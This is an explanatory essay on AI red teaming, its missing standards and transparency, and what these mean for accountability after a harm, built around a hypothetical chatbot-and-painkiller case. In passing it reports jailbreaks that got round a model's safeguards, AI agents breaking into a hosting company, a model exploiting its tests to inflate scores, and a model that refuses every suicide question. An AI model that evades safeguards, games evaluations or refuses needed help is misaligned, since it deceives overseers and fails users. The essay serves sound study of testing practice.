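# Missing standards and transparency in AI red teaming, and what they do to accountability

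## What AI red teaming is and what accountability for a harm requires

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Testers act as people who want the system to fail, or as ordinary users who might cause a failure by accident, so that they find problems before the public does. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do this before a release, sometimes with outside help. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, observe that developers present red teaming as proof of responsibility and regulators rely on it as a protection, while the public knows very little about how it is done. This lack of knowledge matters when a system harms someone and an outsider wants to know whether the developer foresaw the harm.

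### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red teaming". In Cold War exercises, some members of its own forces played the Soviet side, hence the colour, against a blue team that represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal usage to the 1960s. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a history and interview study, traces the idea further back, to the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood.

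Computer security then adopted the practice. A security red team tries to get into an organisation's systems as a real intruder would, under rules of engagement, and examines staff and procedures as well as software. The field also developed coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming still lacks formal procedures for both engagement and disclosure.

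Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and widened its work from security breaches to failures such as offensive or false content. This was a large change because traditional security testing looks for harm to the organisation that owns the system, whereas a chatbot can also harm its users or people who never used it. Sinha and colleagues add that many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix, so a developer who finds one may only be able to build defences around it.

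Most of the methods now in use date from 2022. DeepMind had one language model write test prompts for another, OpenAI documented expert testing of its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic reported on attacks by crowdworkers. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to make models from eight developers misbehave.

Two months later the practice entered US federal policy. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". It added that such testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often perform it. Because the definition describes adversarial methods as usual rather than required, a test could meet it without any attack, as the Center for Cybersecurity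 Policy noted in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*. Critics object to the same looseness in the wider practice. The order also told federal agencies to write guidelines for the testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Anyone who has the set can run it on two models and compare the scores, but the prompts stay the same whatever the model answers. A red teamer reads the answer, changes approach and tries again. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 testing resources and found that some of the software people use for red teaming works much like a benchmark, so the distinction is less clear in practice.

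Penetration testers look for ways through a system's exposed surface and measure the risk of each. Security red teamers also test whether the people and routines around the system would withstand an attack. By that standard, a good deal of AI red teaming is misnamed. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much of it is "just scanning for normal things" that a developer should have checked before release.

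An audit compares a system or an organisation with criteria set beforehand, while a red team works without such a list and is useful because it finds problems nobody thought to write down. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the security literature that treating red teaming as an audit may reduce what people share about possible weaknesses. This complicates accountability, because a red team's findings are the evidence an outsider would most like to see after a harm, but the team may be less candid if it expects to hand them over.

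Every red-teaming exercise also needs a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, and how, so that the test can imitate them. In CSET's example, a bank testing its vault gives its red team lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, but personnel files if it is worried about someone talking their way past the staff. If the vault withstands the lockpicks, the bank still doesn't know whether someone could talk their way in. The threat model also defines what counts as a failure, which is rarely obvious with a system that will discuss any topic.

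### Who does the testing

Feffer and colleagues, who examined six exercises, found three usual kinds of team.

Some developers choose experts as testers, from inside or outside the company. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 for GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the corporate departments that deal with abuse of a product. Experts tend to get more time than other testers, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its text or monitoring its use. Experts also test for uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with other available sources. In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had teams plan simulated biological attacks with and without a language model, and compared the results. Details from such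 work can be an information hazard, meaning that publishing them would itself help someone do harm. Work by experts who are independent of the developer counts as third-party evaluation, though Gillespie and colleagues describe companies rewarding outside experts with credits for using the model or with job opportunities.

Crowds are the next option, either paid crowdworkers or people at a public event. They have limited time and ordinary access. Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers under time limits kept returning to the same risk because they could easily get harmful answers there. Risks that take patience to expose can therefore go untested, even with a large crowd.

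The third kind of team consists of other AI models, which write more attacks than any human team could. Gaps in their training data limit what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues describe, the program that flagged offensive replies was trained on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offence.

All of these teams need a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged the answers to their own attacks. CSET found that more than half of the 18 tools that could run tests directly included AI judges. It found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable those judgements were.

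The public usually reads about red teaming in a system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Cards can use terms broadly. For simplicity, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 used "red teamers" for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red teaming. Cards often report results as summary figures such as the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that testers achieved in the judge's view. There may also be a log of every prompt and response behind those figures, and a testing record, the written account of what the team tested, how, who took part, what they found and what the developer changed. The developer decides how much of that record to include in the card.

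### What an outsider has to be able to ask

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a harm involving a chatbot, the actor is typically the developer, though a named person there is better. The forum may be a court, a regulator or a legislature. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that the forum should also include people who suffered the harm, or their representatives.

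*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) divides accountability into information, discussion and consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a similar test, in which the forum must be able to request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. A forum that never gets the information can still impose a penalty, but it has to guess whether the penalty is justified. In *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call this kind of liability "punishment without proof". They are equally critical of disclosure that leads to no action, which they call "publication without consequence".

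So what information does the forum need? *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and being able to sanction it. Applied to testing that took place before a harm, his list yields five questions:

1. Did anyone test for this harm?
2. What did the tests find?
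3. Who knew before release?
4. What did the developer change, and did anyone retest the change?
5. By what standard should an outsider judge that conduct?

The first two questions establish the facts. Asking who knew connects those facts about the model to people, and without that connection nobody can be held responsible. Asking what was changed and retested shows how the developer acted, since finding a danger and fixing it is different from finding it and releasing the model anyway. The question of a standard has to come last, because the developer's conduct must be known before it can be judged against one. Sanctions depend on the forum's powers, which no testing document can supply.

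Feffer and colleagues raise similar points from the testers' perspective. Their questions for anyone planning an exercise cover the threat model, the threshold of acceptable risk, who will see the reports, who is in charge of each fix and how anyone will check that it works.

### A chatbot and a painkiller

In a hypothetical case, a woman on a blood-thinning drug asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller for her back, using the painkiller's brand name. The chatbot wrongly tells her the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. In its only public statement about testing, the developer describes the model as "extensively red-teamed". In a second version of the case, her lawyer or a regulator obtains the full testing record.

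| Question | From the statement alone | From the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test for this harm? | Unknown | Yes: the threat model covers patients who ask about combining drugs |
| What did the tests find? | Unknown | Six pharmacists asked 400 questions and got 31 dangerous answers |
| Who knew before release? | Unknown | The head of safety and the product director, 19 days earlier |
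| What changed, and did anyone retest it? | Unknown | More refusal training; a retest with the same 400 questions gave 4 dangerous answers, all where the question used a brand name |
| By what standard? | None offered | The developer's own limit of one dangerous answer in 100 |

The statement, if true, establishes only that somebody ran adversarial tests on some version of the model. "Extensively" could refer to hours, people or prompts, and all of that effort might have gone into testing for weapons and hate speech. Even a team that did test medical questions might have tried the wrong kind of prompt, because this woman was asking a plain question in good faith, not attacking the model. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." That is probably too pessimistic, since CSET describes a real exercise whose threat model was a chatbot giving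 false legal information to people with no legal background, and it would need little adaptation for medicine.

The record shows that two named people released the model knowing that it still gave dangerous answers to questions with brand names. They can now explain why. Perhaps they thought a delay would be worse, or expected a filter to catch those answers.

A record can also clear a developer. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers keep changing a model and its safety layers after release, and that the businesses building products on it change the instructions they give it, so the system an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later. If the log had shown the released version answering the brand-name question correctly, attention would shift to whatever changed afterwards, and possibly to another company. A developer who has kept no record, or who will not show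 it, cannot use this defense.

Even with the full record disclosed, two questions remain open. One is whether the woman would have taken the painkiller anyway, which is a matter of causation and needs other evidence. The other is whether one in 100 is a tolerable rate of dangerous answers about medicines. The developer set that limit alone, and the retest result, 4 in 400, exactly matches it, so the developer did nothing wrong by its own standard. The woman's lawyer would need a standard from outside the company to argue that the limit was a bad one.

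## The case that testing without agreed methods works as a seal of approval

In the painkiller case, the developer could truthfully call its model "extensively red-teamed" because nobody has agreed what those words require. Critics of current practice argue that if any adversarial test counts, a company can run an easy one, announce it and get much the same credit as a rival that spent months looking for failures. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, warn that red teaming may become a "rubber stamp" for the industry's products. A company that picks the targets, the testers and the definition of success is in effect certifying itself. In one of their examples, a model can appear fair because nobody asked the red team to look for discrimination.

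Developers use red teaming to reassure people. At a Senate hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had assured him in a private meeting that there would be "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails". This is Blumenthal's memory of a single conversation, and the reassurance didn't last, since he told the story while arguing for enforceable rules.

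### Six exercises with little in common

The best-known version of the charge comes from Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who asked whether red teaming was "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They accept that companies may test well in private, but they think it comes close to security theater to present red teaming, as defined in public documents, as the answer to every possible risk.

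They studied public reports of six exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and read the comments that companies, campaigners and individuals sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, when it asked for advice on carrying out President Biden's order.

The six exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the 2023 DEF CON event. Some teams tested once, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Anthropic's team for Claude 2 focused on national security, but most teams looked for harmful behaviour in general. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowd testers got 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some of the early work called red teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do, with no particular attempt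 to break it.

Disclosure varied as much as method. Organisers published examples of harmful output from only half of the exercises. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks in full, and OpenAI and DeepMind published selections. The organisers of the other three thought the details too sensitive to publish, either because the public was already using the models or because the tests concerned national security. Organisers usually said what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and none gave a full cost. Feffer and colleagues see little risk in publishing costs, and without those figures an outside group can't tell whether it could afford to run a similar test.

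All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Releasing a model after fixing its problems can be reasonable, but developers often left out the details of their fixes, and there was no standard way to report whether a fix had worked. Readers therefore often couldn't tell whether the danger had gone. Feffer and colleagues say this could reduce red teaming to "approval-stamping". They also doubt that a company's own staff would ever recommend blocking a release, because staff have a conflict of interest. Outsiders might recommend it, but they usually lack the power to block one.

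The research papers were no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues sorted them by whether people agree that the behaviour tested is harmful. They call a risk consentive if people agree, as with leaked private data, and dissentive if people define the harm differently, as with hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers put too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some settings. The count can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how serious each risk is. It does show how often a tester has to choose a definition of failure before testing can start.

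In their comments to NIST, companies also complained that the term was vague. Google said that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing, and the Business Roundtable, which represents large American firms, asked for global standards. Companies would have had little reason to ask NIST to end the confusion if they simply benefited from it. They disagreed with campaigners mainly about the role of outsiders. Google wanted external testing only where it was necessary and technically feasible, and saw no need to publish many of the flaws that testers find. Mozilla called for independent testing and for tools to support it.

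### A bank of questions

Feffer and colleagues wrote a question bank for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, with separate parts for before, during and after the testing.

Before testing, the team establishes which version of the model it is testing, what extra training that version has had and which safeguards are already in place. It decides whether it wants a handful of examples, a broad sweep or an estimate of one particular risk, and explains why it put that risk ahead of others. It sets the threshold of acceptable risk and the measure of success, and asks whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. It also has to account for who is on the team and who was left out, how many members work for the developer, and what members stand to gain or lose by finding problems.

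The questions about the testing itself cover time, computing power, instructions, access to the model and any automated tools. The most useful is whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary they are imitating, since an afternoon of testing reveals little about what an attacker could do in a month.

Afterwards, the team decides who sees the reports and who is in charge of each fix, and it justifies anything it withholds or delays. It also adds up what the exercise cost and judges success by the criteria it set at the start.

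Whether a developer sets its limit before or after testing matters for accountability. In the painkiller case, the retest result exactly matched the developer's own limit. If the developer chose that limit after testing, it was only describing its result, not setting a standard that the model could have failed. The record would look the same either way unless the limit was dated.

The questions don't prescribe how a team should attack, so a developer could adopt the question bank and still improvise. Two teams could use quite different methods and both leave accounts that an outsider could follow. The paper describes the bank as a starting point and leaves grading the answers to future research. A developer could answer every question and still have tested badly, but a careful reader would have a better chance of noticing.

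### DEF CON 2023

Researchers from a partner organisation and Data & Society, a research institute in New York, observed the DEF CON exercise. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes it. Participants worked in 50-minute sessions, with 21 challenges to attempt. These included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, claim to be a licensed therapist, or say that some group of people was less valuable than others.

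*Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an account for the White House, presented the event as the first public assessment of its kind. Some participants thought it wasn't red teaming at all. The organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so nobody could discover a kind of failure that the organisers hadn't already thought of. Many practitioners consider finding such failures the whole purpose of red teaming.

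Judges accepted about half of all submissions as real failures, including more than a thousand in which a model revealed the card number. Yet ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported, from the organisers' published findings, that chatbots are "rather hard to trick". The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counted 2,244 participants, whose many messages included attempts that led nowhere. Both findings can be true because participants submitted what they thought had worked, so the accepted submissions were a much smaller share of all attempts. A company and its critics could each quote an accurate finding from this event and leave the public with opposite impressions.

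From the event, their interviews and other research, Friedler and colleagues derived conditions under which red teaming works or fails:

| | It works when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Everyone can agree that testers found one, as with a leaked card number | People dispute the outcome, as with "fairness" |
| Openness | Outsiders have access to the system and learn what testers found | The developer keeps the system and the process closed |
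| Role | It is part of a broader assessment | The developer means it as a seal of approval |
| Follow-up | The organisation has committed people and money to fixes | Nobody has a plan for the findings |

These are informed judgements, as the researchers did not compare exercises that met the conditions with exercises that did not. Two of their aims also conflict, because the more precisely organisers define a flaw in advance, the less room testers have to find something new. DEF CON did well on definition and openness, but its definitions left testers less room for discovery. Feffer and colleagues noticed the same trade-off in their own cases, where vague instructions let testers explore freely but sometimes produced little of practical use.

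### What companies do with the findings

Public documents seldom show what happens between a tester's report and a release. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said testing sometimes came just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive, and the tester who reports it is seen as a nuisance.

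One interviewee, who worked for an outside testing firm, said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win. Another outside tester said his team got into a weather-forecasting system, paused its sensors and generated false disaster reports. Managers were amused at first and thought the material might do well on social media. Once they understood that the flaw lay in the system's architecture and the defenders couldn't repair it, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

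Both of these testers came from outside the developer, so hiring outsiders, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, may not be enough. An outside firm that depends on its client for work may face as much pressure as an employee, or more. Small teams added to the problem. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another organisation's red team was four part-time interns.

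Other interviewees had a standard to work to, and it made their testing narrower. An expert brought in by a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender. Agreed methods existed, in a sense, but companies still treated testing as a formality, so a lack of standards can't fully explain empty testing. A poor standard can also serve as a seal of approval, perhaps a more convincing one because it comes from the state.

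The study shows that findings can meet this kind of resistance, but not how often they do. Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and their stories give the testers' side of each dispute. Chinese companies also work under content rules that companies elsewhere don't share, but the incentive to avoid late and costly changes isn't unique to China.

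### Testing the model and missing the system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teaming has lost its original purpose. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI red teams usually receive a finished model and try to make it produce harmful output. The paper proposes that red teaming cover seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Tests of the model would be only one part of this work. The paper also calls for companies to track each finding, fix problems in order of risk and check that the fixes cause no new ones, and says that red teaming is otherwise "merely a performative exercise".

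In the painkiller case, the pharmacists' 400 questions tested the model. A red team at the inception stage might have asked whether a general-purpose chatbot should answer questions about combining medicines at all. During design, it might have asked what the screen should show a user who mentions a blood thinner. After release, it would have watched for brand names that the pharmacists hadn't used. Each of these steps could have prevented the harm, but even a complete record of the model tests would not include them.

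*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of how practitioners build and use collections of test prompts, supports the point about narrowness. It found that practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. However, OpenAI told NIST that it repeated its red teaming of ChatGPT when the interface changed, even if the underlying model stayed the same. At least one large developer was therefore looking beyond the model before Majumdar and colleagues wrote.

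Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument but no new data, and they concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Their proposal also conflicts with the other critics' views. Feffer and colleagues complain that the term "red teaming" covers too much, while Majumdar and colleagues would have it cover governance, data and the decision to build the system. Such a broad definition would make it even easier for a company to say that it had done some red teaming. The wider scope would help an outsider only if the company also said which stages it had examined and which it had skipped.

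### Missing evidence and missing work

The 2024 study covers only exercises known from public reports and news stories. It states that developers may use other methods it doesn't discuss, and that limited disclosure made a representative sample impossible. When a report omits a fix, the developer may have made one without disclosing it, perhaps for good reason. The study therefore can't show that developers failed to do the work, only that evidence of it is missing. It also found that in every case, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that testing is only for show.

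The research papers vary partly because Feffer and colleagues grouped two literatures under one name. They looked for papers on "jailbreaking", meaning ways to get round a model's safeguards, as well as papers on red teaming, because the techniques are similar in spirit.

The remaining criticism is that careful and careless developers can publish the same sentence about their testing, so the public can't use it to tell them apart. This is also unfair to careful developers. The criticism doesn't assume bad faith, and it would hold even if every developer's private work were excellent.

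Later work mostly confirms that methods are unsettled. Researchers returned to DEF CON a year later to see whether a consensus was forming, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports some clarity but open questions about how to test and what testing can achieve. After 26 interviews and visits to three public events, Singh and colleagues were still asking who should take part and how developers should use the results. They also concluded that red teaming is more useful while a system is still in development, which fits what the Chinese testers said about arriving too late.

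Reporting practice has changed a little. The 2024 DEF CON event was less of a spectacle and more procedural than the 2023 event, and *To Err is AI* (2024) documents how its organisers used it to try out structured reports of flaws. This conference trial did not bind developers. Feffer and colleagues relied on an announcement and a recap from 2023 for the earlier event, but its organisers have since published a full transparency report, as OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) notes.

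The counts in the 2024 study are its most dated part. The figure of half comes from three of six exercises, on models from 2023 or earlier, so it is no guide to what developers disclose today. The finding that no exercise stopped a release covers only six decisions about early chatbots, and we can't infer from it how a developer would act on a more dangerous result now.

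## The developers' case for flexible methods and limited disclosure

Developers accept much of the criticism. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that red teaming cannot determine how risky a model is, and that it needs thresholds set by someone outside the company. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) says that developers test for the same threat in different ways, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their models.

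Developers defend the freedom to choose how they test and the right to withhold some of what they find. They give several reasons, often in passing. Some are about protecting the public or the quality of the test, while others are mainly about protecting the company.

### Looking for failures nobody has listed

A script can only cover failures its writer has thought of. When OpenAI's testers talked to GPT-4o, a model that can speak, it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers. A fixed list of harmful questions would probably have missed this. Ahmad and colleagues therefore often give testers open-ended instructions when the aim is to find new risks.

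Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) make the same argument from their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Benchmarks measure harms that people already know about, so a red team has to help define new ones. In one operation, they connected a language model to speech software and built a system that could talk a victim through a scam. In another, the weak point of a video application was an outdated component, an ordinary software flaw that tests of the AI model alone would not have found.

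Microsoft tested Bing Chat in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a brief from an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 20 specialists first explored the underlying model, GPT-4, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could. More than 50 then tested the product itself in weekly rounds. The second group had a list of risks from the first stage but still found new ones.

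This is a good argument against telling testers which attacks to use, but it does not justify leaving their work unrecorded. Ahmad and colleagues ask each tester to write up findings, usually in a set format that may include the prompts and responses, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Microsoft's team describes its operations under common headings, such as the system, the person the testers imitate, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues published five very different cases in this form. They call it a step towards standardisation, though they warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

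Open-ended red teaming can also produce fixed tests. OpenAI turned testers' prompts into automated tests for its image generator DALL·E 3. Anthropic has experts probe a model by hand, then uses another model to write hundreds or thousands of variations on what they tried. A developer could let testers search freely and still publish how its model did on the resulting fixed test.

### Attacks that other people could reuse

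The information hazard argument is most convincing in biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether the company's model would give out harmful biological information. Anthropic withheld the details as "highly sensitive" and privately briefed governments and other developers. Publishing the successful prompts would have let others try them, and publishing the model's answers would have released the harmful information directly.

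Yet Anthropic's post disclosed quite a lot. It gave the hours spent, the testers' field, and the fact that they used a version without the public product's monitoring. It also reported that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, and that output filters and changes to training reduced the danger. None of that seems likely to help someone build a weapon.

On less dangerous subjects, developers have published the attacks themselves. Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks, hoping to help other developers find harmful outputs before release, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* reports that one such dataset has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, the software its red team uses to automate attacks, while acknowledging that such a tool can do harm as well as good. The hazard evidently depends on what a successful attack yields and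 whether the attack is already known. Ahmad and colleagues are most worried about techniques that are not yet widely known.

Such techniques can stay useful for a long time. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that developers can make attacks harder but can't eliminate them. They also note that some methods work on a wide range of models, so one publication could expose several companies. In early 2025, however, they observed that most models were easy to attack and that real attackers preferred simple methods, so publishing another example of a familiar method would add little danger.

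A developer can also report a serious attack without publishing the method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got around GPT-5.5's safeguards with a single pattern that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had given them. The playbook does not include the pattern, but readers still learn how badly the safeguards failed.

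Of the developers' reasons for secrecy, preventing misuse is the one outsiders have the most reason to accept, because it protects people who have no stake in the company. It applies to the attacks and the model's dangerous answers. It sometimes applies to summaries too, since even saying that a model is reliable on one step of a dangerous task could tell someone where to look for help.

### Tests that leak or go out of date

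A published test can end up in the training data for a developer's next model, which may then do well because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination in its playbook and recommends private or newly written tasks. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic gives similar advice in a research paper, where it also warns that predictable questions can let a model find a shortcut to a passing score.

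Keeping a test secret keeps its future results meaningful, so the secrecy is needed only while somebody plans to use the test again. Nor does the need for secrecy mean that the developer should be the one to keep the test. Anthropic describes a cycle in which one model writes attacks and the company then trains another model to resist them. This is a sensible way to fix a weakness, but attacks that a model has been trained to resist make a poor test of it afterwards.

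In the painkiller case, the developer retested the model with the same questions. If the extra training included any of them, the fall in dangerous answers overstates the improvement. Hiding the questions from the public would not have prevented this. A retest with new questions would have shown whether the model had become safer or had only learned the old ones.

Methods also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings about an early version of a model may be obsolete once the developer improves it or adds safeguards. The problem is worse when a model can use tools and work through long tasks, because its performance then depends on the harness, the software that provides those tools and tracks its work. OpenAI's playbook says that a standard harness suits comparisons between models but can understate what a particular model can do.

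The number of tokens, or units of text, that a model may process during a test also affects its results. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. Scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A standard written for chatbots that answer one question at a time could have missed both problems. CSET, drawing on a December 2024 workshop, likewise found that evaluation methods had not kept up with changes in AI.

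These arguments support revising standards often rather than having none. When METR changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. Rapid change also makes it more valuable to keep records with dates, because an older result means little unless the reader knows which model and harness produced it.

### Trade secrets and legal risk

Ahmad and colleagues suggest using a company's own staff where "IP or legal considerations" make outside testing impractical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if it relies on company secrets or on equipment the developer can't safely share.

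OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes parts of the company's contracts with external testers. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, even outputs the testers produced themselves, and testers need written approval before they publish. In one excerpt, confidentiality generally lapses after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The same excerpt lets a tester disclose information when a law or court order requires it, provided the tester tries to limit the disclosure.

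In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

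One of Reuters' sources said that what companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Disclosure is difficult in these cases. A new training method, for example, might be both a company's main advantage over its rivals and the cause of a dangerous behaviour. But few rivals would gain much from learning how many hours the testers worked or how often an attack failed.

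Competition can also be a reason to publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that social and legal barriers make it hard for companies to share detailed safety information privately with competitors, so they mainly learn about each other's work from what is public. But she also accepts some limits on openness. She helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and her team published an account of its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

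Developers say much less about legal risk. Ahmad and colleagues mention legal considerations only as an obstacle to bringing in outsiders, not as a reason to avoid candid records. The painkiller record shows why a company's lawyers might be nervous, since it names two people who knew about the dangerous answers before release, but it doesn't show whether this fear discourages record-keeping. Fear of legal risk is also a flawed reason for secrecy, because it grows stronger as the finding gets worse, and the secrecy protects the company from the people it may have harmed.

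### Standards that come too soon

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature", with little scientific consensus to guide researchers. If a regulator requires a weak test at this stage, companies may spend years training models to pass it.

Refusal rates show how this could happen. Kumari reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

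Anthropic nevertheless wants standards soon. In a 2024 post, it asks governments to pay for their development and to set up certification for testing firms, so that companies are ready when models become much more capable. In the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 brief, it had called red teaming "more art than science" and said that it aimed to standardise the process. The Forum expects standards in the longer term, and complains that results are hard to compare without them. Developers therefore disagree more about timing and detail than about whether standards should exist.

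One way to avoid making a bad method permanent is to standardise the report instead of the attack. OpenAI comes close to this in its playbook, which asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the tasks they used, the model and safeguards they tested, the time and computing they allowed, and how they checked for misleading results. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI doesn't explain what would count as one. The list also leaves out fixes, retests and the names of those who received the findings. Outside evaluators may never learn those things, but a lawyer or regulator investigating a harm would need them.

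### Which parts of the record need secrecy

A testing record contains many kinds of information, and a reason to withhold one item may not apply to another. The table shows which of the developers' reasons apply to each item. It omits legal risk, which could apply to every row. The entries are judgements, and a developer might fairly dispute some of them in a particular case.

| Item | Reason for secrecy, if any | What the developer could usually publish |
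|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Information hazard if they work in a dangerous field; contamination if the test will be reused | Topics, number of prompts and harmless or retired examples |
| Hazardous outputs | Information hazard | Type and severity of the failure |
| Model version | Trade secret before release; usually none afterwards | Version, test date and differences from the released model |
| Safeguards switched on | Information hazard if exact settings would help people evade them | Which kinds of safeguard were on or off |
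| Testers' expertise and hours | None, though individual testers may want privacy | Fields of expertise and total hours |
| Scoring rule | Information hazard if it spells out a dangerous task; contamination if it gives away answers | Who or what judged the answers, and the threshold for failure |
| Number of attempts | None in most cases | Attempts and successes |
| Fixes | Trade secret if they rely on a private technique; information hazard if the details would help people undo them | The problem addressed, the type of fix and its date |
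| Retests | Contamination for the questions; usually none for the result | The result, and whether the questions were new |

Ahmad and colleagues say a developer "might choose to disclose" several of these items, including the version tested, when the testing took place and the testers' backgrounds.

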